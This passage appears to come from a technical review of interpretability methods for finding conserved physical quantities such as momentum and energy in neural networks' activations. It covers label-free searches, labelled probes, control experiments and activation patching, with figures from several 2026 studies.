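The clearest failure of a label-free search is in *Prediction Is Not Physics* (May 2026). Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues simulated a projectile, a pendulum and a mass on a spring, and trained a network with a single output using two penalties. One punished any change in the output between consecutive time steps, and the other punished too little variation between trajectories. On new trajectories, the output matched the energy with an R² of 0.71 for the projectile, 0.0006 for the pendulum and 0.0002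 for the spring. Adding a small penalty that pulled the output towards the true energy at the first time step raised all three to at least 0.996, but the search then used labels.

Bukowski and colleagues conclude that constancy alone does not determine the energy. This conclusion seems incomplete for the pendulum and the spring, where any smooth function that is exactly constant along trajectories must be a function of the energy. The output could have been a function that rises and then falls as the energy grows, but it may just not have been constant.

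The first penalty is very weak. Time steps are 0.005 seconds apart, and the average squared change in the position of the mass on the spring between steps is about 1/4,000 of the position's variance over a full cycle. A network could therefore output the position and incur almost no penalty. The variance ratio avoids this weakness because it compares states across the whole trajectory.

Training can also stop too early. Another candidate was a weighted sum of simple formulas, trained with the same hint about the energy. After a short run on the pendulum, the sum matched the kinetic energy but not the potential energy, with an R² of 0.78. A longer run with more data raised the R² to 0.9998. The eigenvalue problem avoids this because software solves it exactly. All these experiments used a single run per condition.

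The same study takes its title from a comparison of prediction with conservation. A diffusion model, a network that generates data by removing noise in stages, predicted the motion with a mean squared error between 0.0003 and 0.006. Bukowski and colleagues also adjusted each step to bring a learned energy closer to its starting value. Even so, the energy along the model's trajectories varied 7,500 times as much as in the simulator for the projectile, 23,000 times as much for the spring and 36,000 times as much for the pendulum.

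The ratios exaggerate the failure because the simulator's own energy hardly varies. For the pendulum, the standard deviation of the energy along a generated trajectory was 0.023, while starting energies cover a range of about 14. The trajectories were only one second long, about half a period, so the experiment does not show how far the energy would drift over many periods.

### Mixtures of conserved quantities

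Searching for a constant quantity cannot distinguish one conserved quantity from another. In the two collisions above, total momentum and kinetic energy both have a ratio of 0, and so does any mixture of them. Hänni anticipated this and asked whether the search would at least recover the set of features that the familiar quantities span.

Including products of activations enlarges that set. Suppose two activations in a layer are the momenta of the two balls, and each ball has the same mass in every trajectory. Total momentum P is then the sum of the activations, and kinetic energy K is a weighted sum of their squares. With products of up to four factors, eight independent candidates have a ratio of exactly 0: P, P², P³, P⁴, K, PK, P²K and K². The software may return any eight independent linear combinations of these, and none of them has to resemble momentum.

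One way around this is to count the conserved quantities before trying to name them. Liu and Tegmark (2020), in *AI Poincaré*, treat the states a trajectory visits as a surface in the space of all possible states. Each independent conserved quantity removes one dimension from this surface. A pendulum's state consists of two numbers and its trajectory is a one-dimensional curve, so it has one conserved quantity, its energy. The square of the energy does not count as another because it is not independent of the energy. They tested the method on five systems, including three bodies attracting one another by gravity.

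Another way is to remove each quantity once it has been found. Wetzel and colleagues did this by fixing the angular momentum. *Machine Learning Conservation Laws of Dynamical systems* (2024) generalizes this by generating new trajectories that all share the same value of the quantity just found, then searching again. *Data-Driven Discovery of Conservation Laws from Trajectories via Neural Deflation* (Chen, Kevrekidis and colleagues, 2024) looks for a full set of independent quantities without new data, by changing the training objective after finding each one.

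The method that uses new trajectories would be easy to apply to a trained predictor, since the simulator can produce starting states with any chosen total momentum. But it requires knowing which quantity the first search found, and if that quantity is a mixture, it is awkward to hold fixed. These methods also don't identify which of the independent quantities is momentum.

### Quantities that never change at all

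A ball's mass stays the same throughout a trajectory and differs between trajectories, so it has a ratio of 0 and passes the search as easily as momentum does. The same is true of a spring's stiffness, the background colour or a speck of dust on the camera. If the network receives the masses as input and copies them from layer to layer, they may rank at the top.

Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, showed how strongly a method that contrasts trajectories can favor such things. They studied networks trained to turn video frames into short lists of numbers. Training rewards a network when its prediction for a frame is closer to that frame's numbers than to those of other frames, called negatives. The negatives usually come from other trajectories.

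Gulati and Nemenman added random noise to videos of a wandering dot and of a real pendulum. When the noise changed with every frame, a probe could still read the dot's position and the pendulum's angle from the network's numbers about as accurately as a network trained with labels. When each trajectory had its own fixed noise pattern, accuracy fell as the noise grew stronger, until the probe did little better than guessing. A network that compressed the pendulum video into two numbers arranged its states in a ring that followed the angle, but fixed noise broke the ring into separate clusters for the trajectories. Longer videos of the dot did not help, because the noise pattern identified the trajectory equally well in long and short videos.

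Drawing the negatives from the same trajectory solved the problem, because every frame in the comparison then contained the fixed pattern and the pattern could not help to distinguish them. The errors came close to those of the network trained with labels. Slowly changing noise still caused errors, which were largest when the noise persisted for about as long as the trajectory, though they shrank as trajectories grew longer.

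This repair doesn't work in a search for conserved quantities, because comparisons within one trajectory cancel everything that stays constant along it, including energy and total momentum. A variance ratio also can't distinguish a conserved quantity from a fixed noise pattern, since both stay constant along a trajectory and the search selects for exactly that.

Filters for false discoveries don't exclude masses either. The procedure in *From Data to Laws* (Ray, 2026) accepts a formula only if its value is nearly constant along each trajectory and varies enough between trajectories. On nine simulated systems, it found a conservation law in each of the four that have one and none in the other five. But a mass that differs enough between trajectories also meets both requirements.

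The experimenter has to distinguish momentum from other quantities that stay constant during a video, such as the background or the objects' masses. Changing the background halfway through a video changes anything that tracks the background but doesn't affect momentum. For masses, the experimenter can simulate many trajectories with each set of masses and compute the total variance separately for each set before averaging. A mass then has zero variance in the denominator and is excluded, as a fixed number is. Bao needed neither precaution because every video showed the same pendulum against the same background.

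### Searching for total momentum

Bao's search could not have found momentum, because a pendulum's momentum is not conserved. The pivot pushes on the weight and changes its momentum throughout the swing. A freely moving ball keeps its momentum, but it also keeps its velocity and kinetic energy, so finding a constant quantity would not show that it was momentum. A search for momentum needs at least two bodies that interact only with each other, such as the two balls joined by a spring, and starting states that give a range of total momenta. Bao names systems with contacts and several interacting objects as part of the main open question.

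It makes sense to begin with weighted sums of activations. *Machine Learning Conservation Laws of Dynamical systems* recommends the same order for raw trajectories, because conserved quantities that are weighted sums of the state are easy to compute directly, leaving only the others for machine learning. Total momentum is the sum of the balls' momenta, so this search can find it if the network stores each ball's momentum. Energy involves squares, so the search cannot find it unless the network has already computed it. If the network stores masses and velocities separately, the search must include products of two activations to find momentum, mv, but it would still miss kinetic energy, ½mv², which has three factors.

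The search can then use the reversed inputs from the previous section. Reversal changes the sign of total momentum but leaves energy, masses and backgrounds the same, so it can separate momentum from the other quantities in a mixture. In the first collision, the candidate 2P + K is 1.5 for the original motion and 5.5 for the reversed motion. Half the difference is −2, which is 2P, and half the sum is 3.5, which is K.

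The experimenter can also build reversal into the search from the start by adding the squared sum of a candidate's values on each reversed pair, averaged over pairs, to the numerator of the variance ratio. This replaces W with W + S, where S is the table from the search with reversed pairs, computed for the same terms. The search is still a single eigenvalue problem, but a candidate now scores near 0 only if it both stays constant over time and changes sign under reversal.

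The centre-of-mass velocity and the cube of the momentum still pass both tests, so the experimenter also needs the earlier rule for doubling every mass, which excludes them. The momentum of a single ball is not conserved, so the experimenter can find it only from transformed pairs.

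## Scoring a candidate against the simulator's values

A label-free search ends with a direction whose value follows the rules for momentum. The simulator's record of masses and velocities can then show whether that value is momentum. The comparison takes a few lines of code, but a candidate can easily score high for the wrong reason.

### Fix the search before looking

A search involves many choices, such as which layer to use, which combinations of activations to discard, and which of several low-λ directions to report. An experimenter who makes these choices by checking which option best matches the true momentum is using labels in the search. With few trajectories, this can produce a match by chance. Over 50 trajectories, a direction unrelated to total momentum typically has a correlation with it of about 0.14 in absolute value, and the best of 100 such directions has a correlation of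 nearly 0.4.

One safeguard is to develop the search on some networks, write down the settings, and score it on others. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao chose the number of directions on three development networks before scoring three new ones. Modgil (2026) was stricter in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, a study of networks trained on simulated fluid flow, publishing the hypotheses, pass marks and analysis code in advance and using a fixed script to open the test data only once.

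Modgil's results also show why a hypothesis should be tested on newly trained networks. The study compared autoencoders, which compress their input and then redraw it, with and without a regularizer, an extra training term that keeps activations varied and uncorrelated. Modgil predicted that the regularizer would lower the score of a label-free search by at least 0.20. For autoencoders that drew the fluid's local rotation, the score dropped by 0.26 in the networks used to develop the hypothesis but by only 0.15 in newly trained networks on the same test data, so the prediction failed. Each group had only three networks per condition. An experimenter searching for momentum should train several new networks and report each one's score, since an average can hide a network where the search failed.

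### Allow for the unit, sign and offset

The search does not determine the unit, sign or offset of a candidate's value f, so the experimenter first fits a gain a and an offset b that make a·f + b as close as possible to the true momentum.

Suppose the candidate gives 2.5 on a trajectory with total momentum −1, and −1 on a trajectory with total momentum 6. Multiplying by a gain of −2 and adding an offset of 4 converts both outputs to the correct momentum. On a third trajectory with momentum 3, the candidate should then give 0.5, and any other value counts as an error. In practice, the gain and offset are fitted on a few labelled trajectories, and R² is computed on the rest. This uses far less information from the labels than fitting a probe, which has a weight for every activation. Each trained network needs its own gain and offset.

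A straight-line fit penalises a distorted version of momentum. If momentum is spread evenly between −1 and 1, its cube reaches an R² of 0.84 with the best slope and offset. A rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values, gives 1. Noise would lower both scores, so reporting both helps to distinguish a distorted momentum variable from a noisy one.

### Test on new trajectories and unfamiliar masses

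Total momentum is the same in every frame of a trajectory, so 100 frames from each of 50 trajectories give 5,000 examples but only 50 different values. As when testing predictions, the experimenter should split the data by trajectory, or a probe can score well just by identifying which trajectory a frame came from.

A candidate can score misleadingly well even on new trajectories if they come from the same narrow range. Suppose the masses are spread evenly from 1 to 3 and the velocities evenly from 2 to 4. The weighted sum 3m + 2v − 6 then matches mv with an R² of 0.975, so a layer that holds mass and velocity separately would appear to hold momentum. At a mass of 6 and a velocity of 8, the sum is 28, but the momentum is 48.

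Testing outside the training range, with the weights, gain and offset unchanged, exposes this kind of approximation. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) applies such a test to a linear probe, using simulations whose masses, initial velocities or gravitational constant lie outside the training range. The experimenter should also check the network's predictions on the simulations used for the test, because if those predictions are inaccurate, a poor score for the candidate is only weak evidence about what the network computes inside the training range.

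A milder test is to change the scene but keep the physics. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) used simulated videos of rolling balls, collisions and projectiles to probe three video generators, which create video by removing noise in stages. After fitting a probe in one scene, they changed the floor, the object's shape, the camera angle or the number of balls, and refitted only the probe's gain and offset on ten videos.

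| Video generator | Median R² in the original scene | Median R² in changed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.30 |

The probes for momentum and the ball's radius transferred worst. A ball's mass depended on its size in these scenes, so the momentum probe probably relied partly on how large the ball looked.

### Fit a labelled probe as a reference

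An R² of 0.85 for a label-free candidate could mean that the search worked almost perfectly on a noisy layer, or that it missed much of the information in a clean one. A labelled linear probe on the same activations helps to distinguish these cases. The search can only return a weighted sum of the activations, and the probe, fitted by least squares, is the weighted sum with the highest possible R² on the fitting data.

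With hundreds of activations, plain least squares also fits noise. Suppose two activations both equal the momentum, apart from tiny errors. Weights of 1,000 and −999 would reproduce the momentum and magnify the errors, which might happen to improve the fit on the examples at hand. Ridge regression discourages this by adding a penalty on large weights. It minimizes

Σ (w·h + b − p)² + λ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty (it is unrelated to the λ of the eigenvalue problems). In this example, the penalty favours weights near 0.5 and 0.5, which average the errors instead of magnifying them.

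Kneifl and colleagues' procedure is a good one to follow for momentum. They divide the videos into five groups, fit the probe on four, and test it on the fifth, rotating until every group has been the test group. Before each fit, they rescale each activation to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because the penalty would otherwise fall more heavily on activations with small values. The rescaling and the choice of λ use only the four fitting groups. Repeating this at every layer shows where in the network a probe can read the quantity.

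The experimenter should choose the layer on separate validation trajectories, because the best test score among 30 layers is partly luck. The label-free search should also choose its layer on separate data, but it must judge candidates by how well they obey the rules, for example by a low λ on held-out pairs. On new data, a labelled probe trained on few trajectories can score below a label-free candidate, so its score is a useful reference but not a strict upper limit.

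### How velocity scores 0.8 for momentum

Suppose each ball has a mass of 1 or 3 with equal chance, and its velocity is unrelated to its mass and averages zero. A network that holds only velocity cannot distinguish a light ball from a heavy one, so the best guess for momentum is the average mass times the velocity, or 2v. The true momentum is v for a light ball and 3v for a heavy one, so the guess is off by |v| in both cases.

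The squared error is therefore v² for every ball. The average squared momentum is the average of v² and 9v², or 5v². The guess leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, so R² is 0.8. A labelled probe and a label-free search would both get this score, but their agreement would not confirm that the network represents momentum.

In general, the R² for velocity alone is the square of the average mass divided by the average squared mass. Spreading the masses evenly between 1 and 3 raises R² to 0.92, which makes the problem worse. Masses of 1 and 9 lower it to 0.61. If the logarithm of the mass follows a bell curve over a range like the one Cranmer and colleagues used, R² is only 0.37.

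Scoring each mass separately also reveals the problem, provided that the gain and offset stay the same for every mass:

| Balls included | True momentum | Best guess from velocity | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both masses | v or 3v | 2v | 0.8 |
| Mass 1 only | v | 2v | 0 |
| Mass 3 only | 3v | 2v | 0.89 |

A real momentum direction would score 1 in every row. If the experimenter refits the gain for each mass, velocity also scores 1 in both groups, because momentum is proportional to velocity when mass is fixed. The experimenter could still tell them apart by their gains, since velocity needs a gain of 1 for light balls and 3 for heavy ones, while momentum needs the same gain for both.

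Another solution is to remove velocity first. The experimenter fits a straight line on the true velocity to both the momentum and the candidate, then subtracts what each fit predicts. The momentum that remains is −v for light balls and v for heavy ones. A direction that tracks only velocity has nothing left after the subtraction, so it explains none of the remaining momentum, while a real momentum direction explains all of it. Modgil removed elapsed time from fluid quantities in the same way. Many of these quantities fall steadily as a flow decays, so a network that represented only elapsed time would otherwise have scored well.

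Removing velocity shows that a candidate contains information about mass, but with only two masses it can't show that the candidate is momentum. For example, √m·v equals v for light balls and 1.73v for heavy ones. Multiplying it by 2.73 and subtracting 1.73v gives v and 3v, exactly the momentum of each, so √m·v would also pass perfectly. Comparing the gains for each mass rules it out, because √m·v needs a gain of 1 for light balls and 1.73 for heavy ones to equal momentum.

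The same idea can be expressed as a gain in score:

gain = R²(velocity and candidate together) − R²(velocity alone)

In the example, a momentum direction gains 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which is all that was left to explain, and a velocity direction gains 0. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) used this kind of subtraction on models that turn a sentence into human movement. These models estimate the finished movement at each denoising step, and Ghorbani asked whether their activations contained information about physics that the estimate did not yet show.

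The activations appeared to beat the usual baselines. After Ghorbani tuned the baseline and activation probes with equal care, adding a layer's activations to the estimate improved the scores for balance and flight by at most 0.01. A test with a planted signal showed that the method could have detected a gain of that size. The exception was the speed at which bodies fell during jumps, for which one model's activations added about 0.08 early on. A velocity baseline for momentum needs equally careful tuning, because a poorly fitted baseline leaves part of the velocity for the candidate to explain.

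### What each control rules out

| Control | What the experimenter does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Repeats the search and the probe on a copy with random weights | The network's design and input, without any training, account for the score |
| Shuffled labels | Gives each trajectory the true values of another and refits the probe | The probe can fit arbitrary values, or information leaks between the fitting and test sets |
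| Raw input | Fits the same kind of probe to the network's input | The network only passes on something that was already easy to read |
| Rival quantities | Scores the candidate against velocity, mass, energy and so on | The candidate tracks something that usually rises and falls with momentum |

Random weights can preserve much of the physics in a network's input. Modgil found that a label-free search in an untrained network recovered a direction that correlated with the fluid's energy at 0.95. This happened because energy is half the average squared velocity, and velocity was the input. Results also varied widely among Bao's untrained networks, so comparing against a single untrained copy isn't enough.

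A score above the untrained network's shows that training helped, but not that learning the physics did. Modgil trained one network to predict its own representation of later frames of the fluid. A probe recovered enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid swirls, with an R² of 0.93, against 0.73 for the untrained network. Modgil also trained a copy on invented dynamics that broke the laws of fluid motion, and the probe scored slightly higher on it than on the network trained on real physics. In a search for momentum, the equivalent would be a network trained on balls that change velocity at random when they collide. If a probe recovers momentum from that network just as well, the result does not depend on the network having learned how collisions work.

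Shuffling should move whole trajectories, because neighbouring frames would otherwise keep nearly the same labels. When Kneifl and colleagues shuffled the true values across videos, the average R² fell to −0.06, about what guessing gives. In a label-free search, the experimenter can instead pair each state with the reversed version of an unrelated state. Any direction's values on the two states should then be unrelated, and the ratio R from the search with reversed pairs should be near 1 even for the best direction. A much lower R on held-out pairs would point to an error in the procedure.

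The raw-input probe needs care because activations cannot contain information that the input lacks. When Kneifl and colleagues added heavy noise to a video, a probe on the input did no better than chance, while a probe on the activations recovered the ball's motion well. The network had therefore made the information much easier to read, but a more flexible probe on the input might have recovered some of it. Ghorbani found such a case in the video generator Wan 2.1. In earlier work, a linear probe on the generator's compressed video could not distinguish plausible events from implausible ones. When Ghorbani gave the probe the size of the local change between frames, it chose correctly in 78% of pairs. For momentum, the raw-input probe should receive products of mass and change in position as well as the frames.

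The quantities a candidate might represent are often correlated in ordinary simulations. In Kneifl and colleagues' videos of collisions, the magnitude of the total momentum and the kinetic energy correlated at 0.85, and both correlated with the total mass at more than 0.7. A probe for one of these quantities would partly recover the others unless the starting states made them vary independently.

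A candidate for a ball's momentum at one moment may also track its momentum at another. A network that receives a whole video at once can use later frames to compute activations for earlier ones. In Kneifl and colleagues' collision videos, the speed after impact could be predicted from activations before it, with 51 to 80% of the R² achieved using activations after it. The speeds before and after impact were almost unrelated, so the probe could not have inferred one from the other. A candidate for one ball's momentum should therefore be scored against that ball's momentum at several times.

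### Speed before direction in video encoders

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) fitted probes at every layer of two kinds of video encoder, networks that turn a video into activations. V-JEPA 2 was trained to predict its own representation of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2 was trained to fill in missing pixels. Neither was trained to predict velocity or any other physical quantity.

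The main test used 392 simulated clips of a ball moving in a straight line, with eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting points. Another 280 clips showed a ball accelerating from rest. Joseph and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the whole clip before fitting a linear probe.

Probes could read the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from the early layers, but could read its direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network. Before that point, information about direction was in fragments tied to particular parts of the image, and a probe trained on one half of the picture worked poorly on the other. At the same depth, probes on V-JEPA 2 also became able to distinguish possible from impossible events. Their accuracy rose from about 50% to between 85 and 95%, peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output.

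The order matters for a search that uses reversed motion, because reversing the motion changes its direction, and so the sign of its velocity, but not its speed. A search of only the first few layers would probably fail, and a search of only the last layer would miss the place where the quantity is easiest to read. The early speed result may be partly due to the input, since each patch V-JEPA 2 receives covers two consecutive frames and already shows some movement.

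Joseph and colleagues then measured how widely the network spread the information. They trained a probe for direction of motion, removed everything the probe used from the activations, and trained another on what remained, repeating this until the probes performed near chance. This took roughly 40 to 50 independent features at about a third of the network's depth, and up to 80 near the output. Speed occupied between 16 and 31 dimensions. With 1,024 activations and only a few hundred clips, some of these dimensions may have arisen by chance, and running the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network would give a useful comparison.

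The spread mattered when they tried to steer the activations, meaning to change them so that a probe's output would give a different direction of motion. They built the change from probes trained on 240 clips, applied it to 103 other clips, and measured the result with a separate probe trained only on those 103. The target was 90°, and without steering the separate probe's reading was 82.9° away on average. Steering along one to five of the original probes left an error of more than 50°, while steering along 20 together reduced it to 11.9°.

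This is good evidence that many directions in the activations carry the same information. It doesn't show that the network uses the information, because the experiment changed a probe's output and not the network's predictions. It also doesn't show whether the network represents momentum, because every ball had a mass of 1 kg, which made momentum and velocity numerically equal.

### Weak velocity in a video generator

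Jain and Wu (2026), in *RIGIDBENCH*, applied several of these controls to Wan 2.2, a 5-billion-parameter video generator trained to remove noise from compressed video. They compared the released model with an untrained copy and with a version they trained further on 5,000 simulated clips of falling, bouncing and colliding objects. The simulator recorded every object's position, velocity, orientation and contacts.

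For each object and moment, Jain and Wu averaged the activations at the places the object occupied in the picture. They fitted linear and nonlinear probes at all 30 layers and five levels of noise, keeping the clips for fitting and testing separate. The table shows the average R² for position:

| Version of Wan 2.2 | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Released model | 0.71 | 0.88 |
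| Released model after training on simulated clips | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Shuffled labels gave scores very close to zero. The untrained copy did well because its input is arranged like the picture, and the nonlinear probe could extract most of the position from that arrangement alone. The effect of training is easier to see with the linear probe. The scores in the last row may be slightly inflated because the extra training used the same clips as the probes.

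Velocity was much harder to read. In the released model, the linear probe's R² averaged about −15, and its best result at any layer and noise level was −1.50. The nonlinear probe averaged −0.01 and reached 0.28 at best. A score of −15 suggests a problem with the fit, because a ridge probe with a strong enough penalty would predict roughly the average and score about zero. The nonlinear result is better evidence that velocity was only weakly readable, though a better-tuned probe might have scored higher.

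Kneifl and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the related model Wan 2.1. Their ridge probes recovered speed and direction from it with high accuracy. Among other differences between the two experiments, Wan 2.1 was the larger model, at 14 billion parameters, and its videos showed one or a few balls in plain scenes. Jain and Wu used everyday objects in photorealistic rooms and tried to recover the velocity at each moment. The results therefore don't settle whether these generators represent velocity in general. Jain and Wu did not report a probe for momentum.

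### When one direction is not enough

A search for a single direction can miss a quantity that a network spreads over many directions. The eigenvalue methods can combine weak copies of a quantity in one layer, because a direction is a weighted sum of all the layer's activations. But before solving the equations, experimenters usually discard combinations of activations that vary little, and this may remove a quantity that is spread thinly.

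Suppose a quantity is spread evenly across 128 equally noisy components, and a probe on all of them reaches an R² of 0.93. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 0.93 ÷ 0.07, or about 13. Keeping only 32 components cuts the signal, and so the ratio, to a quarter, or about 3.3, so even the best remaining direction reaches an R² of only 0.77.

Something like this may have happened in Modgil's autoencoders. Modgil reduced the activations to 32 components and looked for the directions that stayed steadiest along a trajectory, much as in the search for conserved quantities. With the regularizer, these directions tracked enstrophy less well, but labelled probes recovered it better:

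| Autoencoder | Label-free directions, correlation with enstrophy | Labelled probe, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Draws velocity, no regularizer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Draws velocity, with regularizer | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Draws rotation, no regularizer | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Draws rotation, with regularizer | 0.65 | 0.96 |

Modgil suggests that the regularizer preserved the information but spread it more widely. This explanation is uncertain because the regularizer also made the autoencoders reconstruct their input about 25 times less accurately. Either way, a researcher who had run only the label-free search would have concluded that the regularized networks represented enstrophy less well.

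A single direction can also fit poorly when a network represents a quantity along a curve. Angles wrap around, so 359° and 1° are almost the same direction of motion, and a network needs at least two numbers, such as the sine and cosine, to represent an angle smoothly. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found that activations in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 followed smooth curves as the camera moved, and that steering along the curve gave more coherent results than steering along a straight line. Momentum along one axis doesn't wrap around, but a network could still represent it along a curve that no single direction follows well over the whole range.

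It therefore makes sense to score groups of directions as well as the best one. The experimenter takes the k directions with the lowest λ, fits a labelled probe on those k values alone, and records R² as k grows from 1 to perhaps 50. If the score rises from 0.4 with one direction to 0.95 with twenty, the search found the right subspace, but the quantity does not lie along a single direction. Each extra direction gives the probe another weight to fit to the labels, so the experimenter should run the same test on k random directions from the same layer. A probe can often reconstruct momentum from enough random directions too, so the result counts only if the selected directions reach a high score with far fewer.

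## Testing whether the network uses the variable

A direction in a network's activations can match the true momentum on new trajectories and pass every control in the previous section even if the network doesn't use it to make predictions, because those checks measure the activations without changing them. To test whether the network uses the direction, the experimenter has to change the activations while the network runs and see whether the predicted motion changes as mechanics requires.

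### How a network can hold momentum without using it

A network can predict the motion of the two balls joined by a spring without using momentum, by tracking their velocities and dividing each force by the mass. Some weighted sum of a layer's activations may still come close to mass times velocity, even in an untrained network. If the later layers don't use that sum, momentum can be read from the activations but doesn't affect the prediction.

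Networks can do without conserved quantities especially easily, because the current state already determines the next state. Liao and Cao therefore call next-state prediction from the full state the worst case for finding a network that uses a conserved quantity.

### Exchanging one value between two states

The standard tool is activation patching, in which the experimenter copies activations from one run of a network into another and checks whether the output changes accordingly. The copy often covers a layer's whole list of activations. Testing a single variable requires a narrower version that copies only the component along one direction. Liao and Cao do this as follows:

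1. Pick two states at random from the simulated trajectories, a target s and a donor s′.
2. Run the network on both and record the activations h(s) and h(s′) at the layer where the direction was found.
3. Scale the direction to length 1, call it u, and replace the target's activations with h(s) + u(u·h(s′) − u·h(s)).
4. Run the remaining layers on the altered activations to get a new prediction for the next time step.
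5. Record how much the output changed, and how much the donor's true value differs from the target's.
6. Repeat for many pairs and compute the correlation between the two changes.

Suppose a layer has two activations and u = (0.6, 0.8). A target with activations (1, 2) has a value of 2.2 along u, and a donor with activations (3, 4) has a value of 5. Step 3 adds 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) to the target's activations, which gives (2.68, 4.24). The target's value along u is now 5, and its component at right angles to u is unchanged.

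A correlation near 1 means the output follows the donor's value, and one near 0 means it doesn't. Liao and Cao stop after one time step because errors build up over a longer rollout and would obscure the result.

For momentum, mechanics also predicts the size of the change. Let the target be the heavy ball from the earlier examples, with mass 3, position 4 and velocity −1, and the donor a ball of mass 1 with velocity 3. Their momenta are −3 and 3. With a time step of 0.1, and ignoring the spring's small effect over one step, the prediction depends on what the later layers take from the direction:

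| What the later layers take from the direction | Target's velocity after the exchange | Predicted next position |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 3.9 |
| Momentum | 1 | 4.1 |
| Velocity | 3 | 4.3 |

So the exchange can distinguish momentum from velocity, provided that the donor and the target have different masses.

Total momentum is harder to test because there are several ways to raise it. Suppose the exchange raises the total momentum of the two balls, with masses 1 and 3, by 4. If the network stores the motion of the centre of mass, both balls should speed up by 1. If it stores each ball's momentum separately, the exchange might add 2 to each, which speeds up the light ball by 2 and the heavy ball by 0.67. The total momentum of the predicted state rises by 4 in both cases, so it makes sense to check that first, then compare the balls' changes in velocity to see how the network stores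 momentum.

The simulator can compute the correct outcome of any such edit. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) edits one component of one object's velocity inside a network trained on two moving objects, lets the network run on its own predictions, and compares the result with a simulation that starts from the edited velocity.

A weakness of the exchange is that the best direction for reading a quantity may be a poor one for changing it. The three-activation layer from the search with reversed pairs holds x + v, x + p and v + p, which are 3, 1 and −4 for the heavy ball. Raising its momentum from −3 to 3 along the momentum direction changes the activations to −1, 5 and 0. The momentum direction now gives 3, as intended, but the position reading also changes from 4 to 2 and the velocity reading from −1 to −3. If the prediction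 changes, the altered position may be the reason.

Copying all the activations of the ball's reversed partner avoids this. Those activations are 5, 7 and 4, which give position 4, velocity 1 and momentum 3. But this copy changes velocity and momentum together, so it can't show which one the network uses. The two edits are most useful together. If the full copy changes the prediction and the narrow exchange does not, the network uses the ball's motion but probably not through the direction that the search found.

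### Random directions and shuffled labels

Almost any large enough change to a network's activations changes its output, so the exchange needs controls. Liao and Cao use two and require both to give a correlation near zero.

In the random-direction control, the experimenter repeats the exchange along a direction chosen at random to measure how much the output moves when the edit has nothing to do with the quantity. The output usually moves at least slightly, because in a layer with 256 activations a random direction typically overlaps with any given direction by about 1/16. The overlap grows if the experimenter overwrites several directions at once. The random edit should also move the activations about as far as the real one. Activations often barely vary along a random direction, so the exchange may barely change them, and comparing the real edit with such a small one would exaggerate the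 real edit's effect.

In the shuffled-label control, the experimenter assigns each state the true value of another state, refits the probe, and exchanges activations along the resulting direction. Fitted directions tend to lie where the activations vary most, so exchanging along them may change the output whatever the probe was meant to find. A label-free search has no labels to shuffle, but the experimenter can run it on mismatched pairs, as in the earlier control, and exchange along the best direction it finds.

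For momentum, the experimenter should add the velocity direction as a third control. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, also recommends patching in activations from unrelated states.

### Energy that a network holds but ignores

Liao and Cao trained networks with fewer than 100,000 weights on several simulated systems. In a feed-forward network that predicted a pendulum's next state, a probe recovered the energy with an R² of 1.00. Swapping the energy between states gave a correlation of −0.01, and the swap had 0.3 times the effect of a random direction. Recurrent and transformer networks gave correlations of 0.02.

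They then froze the pendulum network and trained a small extra network, called a head, on its activations. The head had to output the pendulum's turning point, which depends only on the energy. The same exchange now gave a correlation of 0.97, and the effect was 25 times that of a random direction. They repeated both tests on other systems, training a head for the conserved quantity each time:

| System and quantity | R² of the probe | Correlation, next-state prediction | Correlation, trained head |
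|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Electrical circuit, energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Particle orbiting a centre, angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Wave on a 32-point grid, energy | 0.13 or 0.99, depending on the network | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Two bodies under gravity, energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Poseidon-B, kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

Liao and Cao tested Poseidon-B, a published model with 158 million weights that predicts how fluids flow. They did not train it, so the result doesn't depend on their choice of training. They tested the deepest level of its encoder, the part of the model that compresses the input, on simulated flows of an incompressible fluid.

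They conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity, and that a high R² is no evidence either way. The first column of correlations is good evidence that a quantity can be readable from the network but irrelevant to its prediction, but the rest of the argument is weaker.

### What the trained heads add

If a head trained to output the energy from frozen activations simply learns the probe's weights, the exchange changes its output by exactly the difference between the donor's value and the target's, and the correlation is 1. The correlation of 0.97 therefore follows almost automatically from the R² of 1.00. It confirms that the direction holds the energy, which the probe had already shown. Because the pendulum network itself never changed, the result doesn't show that the network would have used the energy under a different objective.

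The heads are still useful as a positive control. They show that the exchange changes the energy in a form that a later computation can use, so the near-zero effect on next-state prediction isn't due to a faulty edit.

For the wave, the energy could be read from the network trained on next states with an R² of only 0.13, so overwriting the "energy" direction in it probably wouldn't do anything. The R² of 0.99 comes from a second network, which Liao and Cao trained to output the energy. Together, the two networks support the claim that the training objective affects whether a network holds the energy in a readable form, but they don't show a network holding a quantity without using it.

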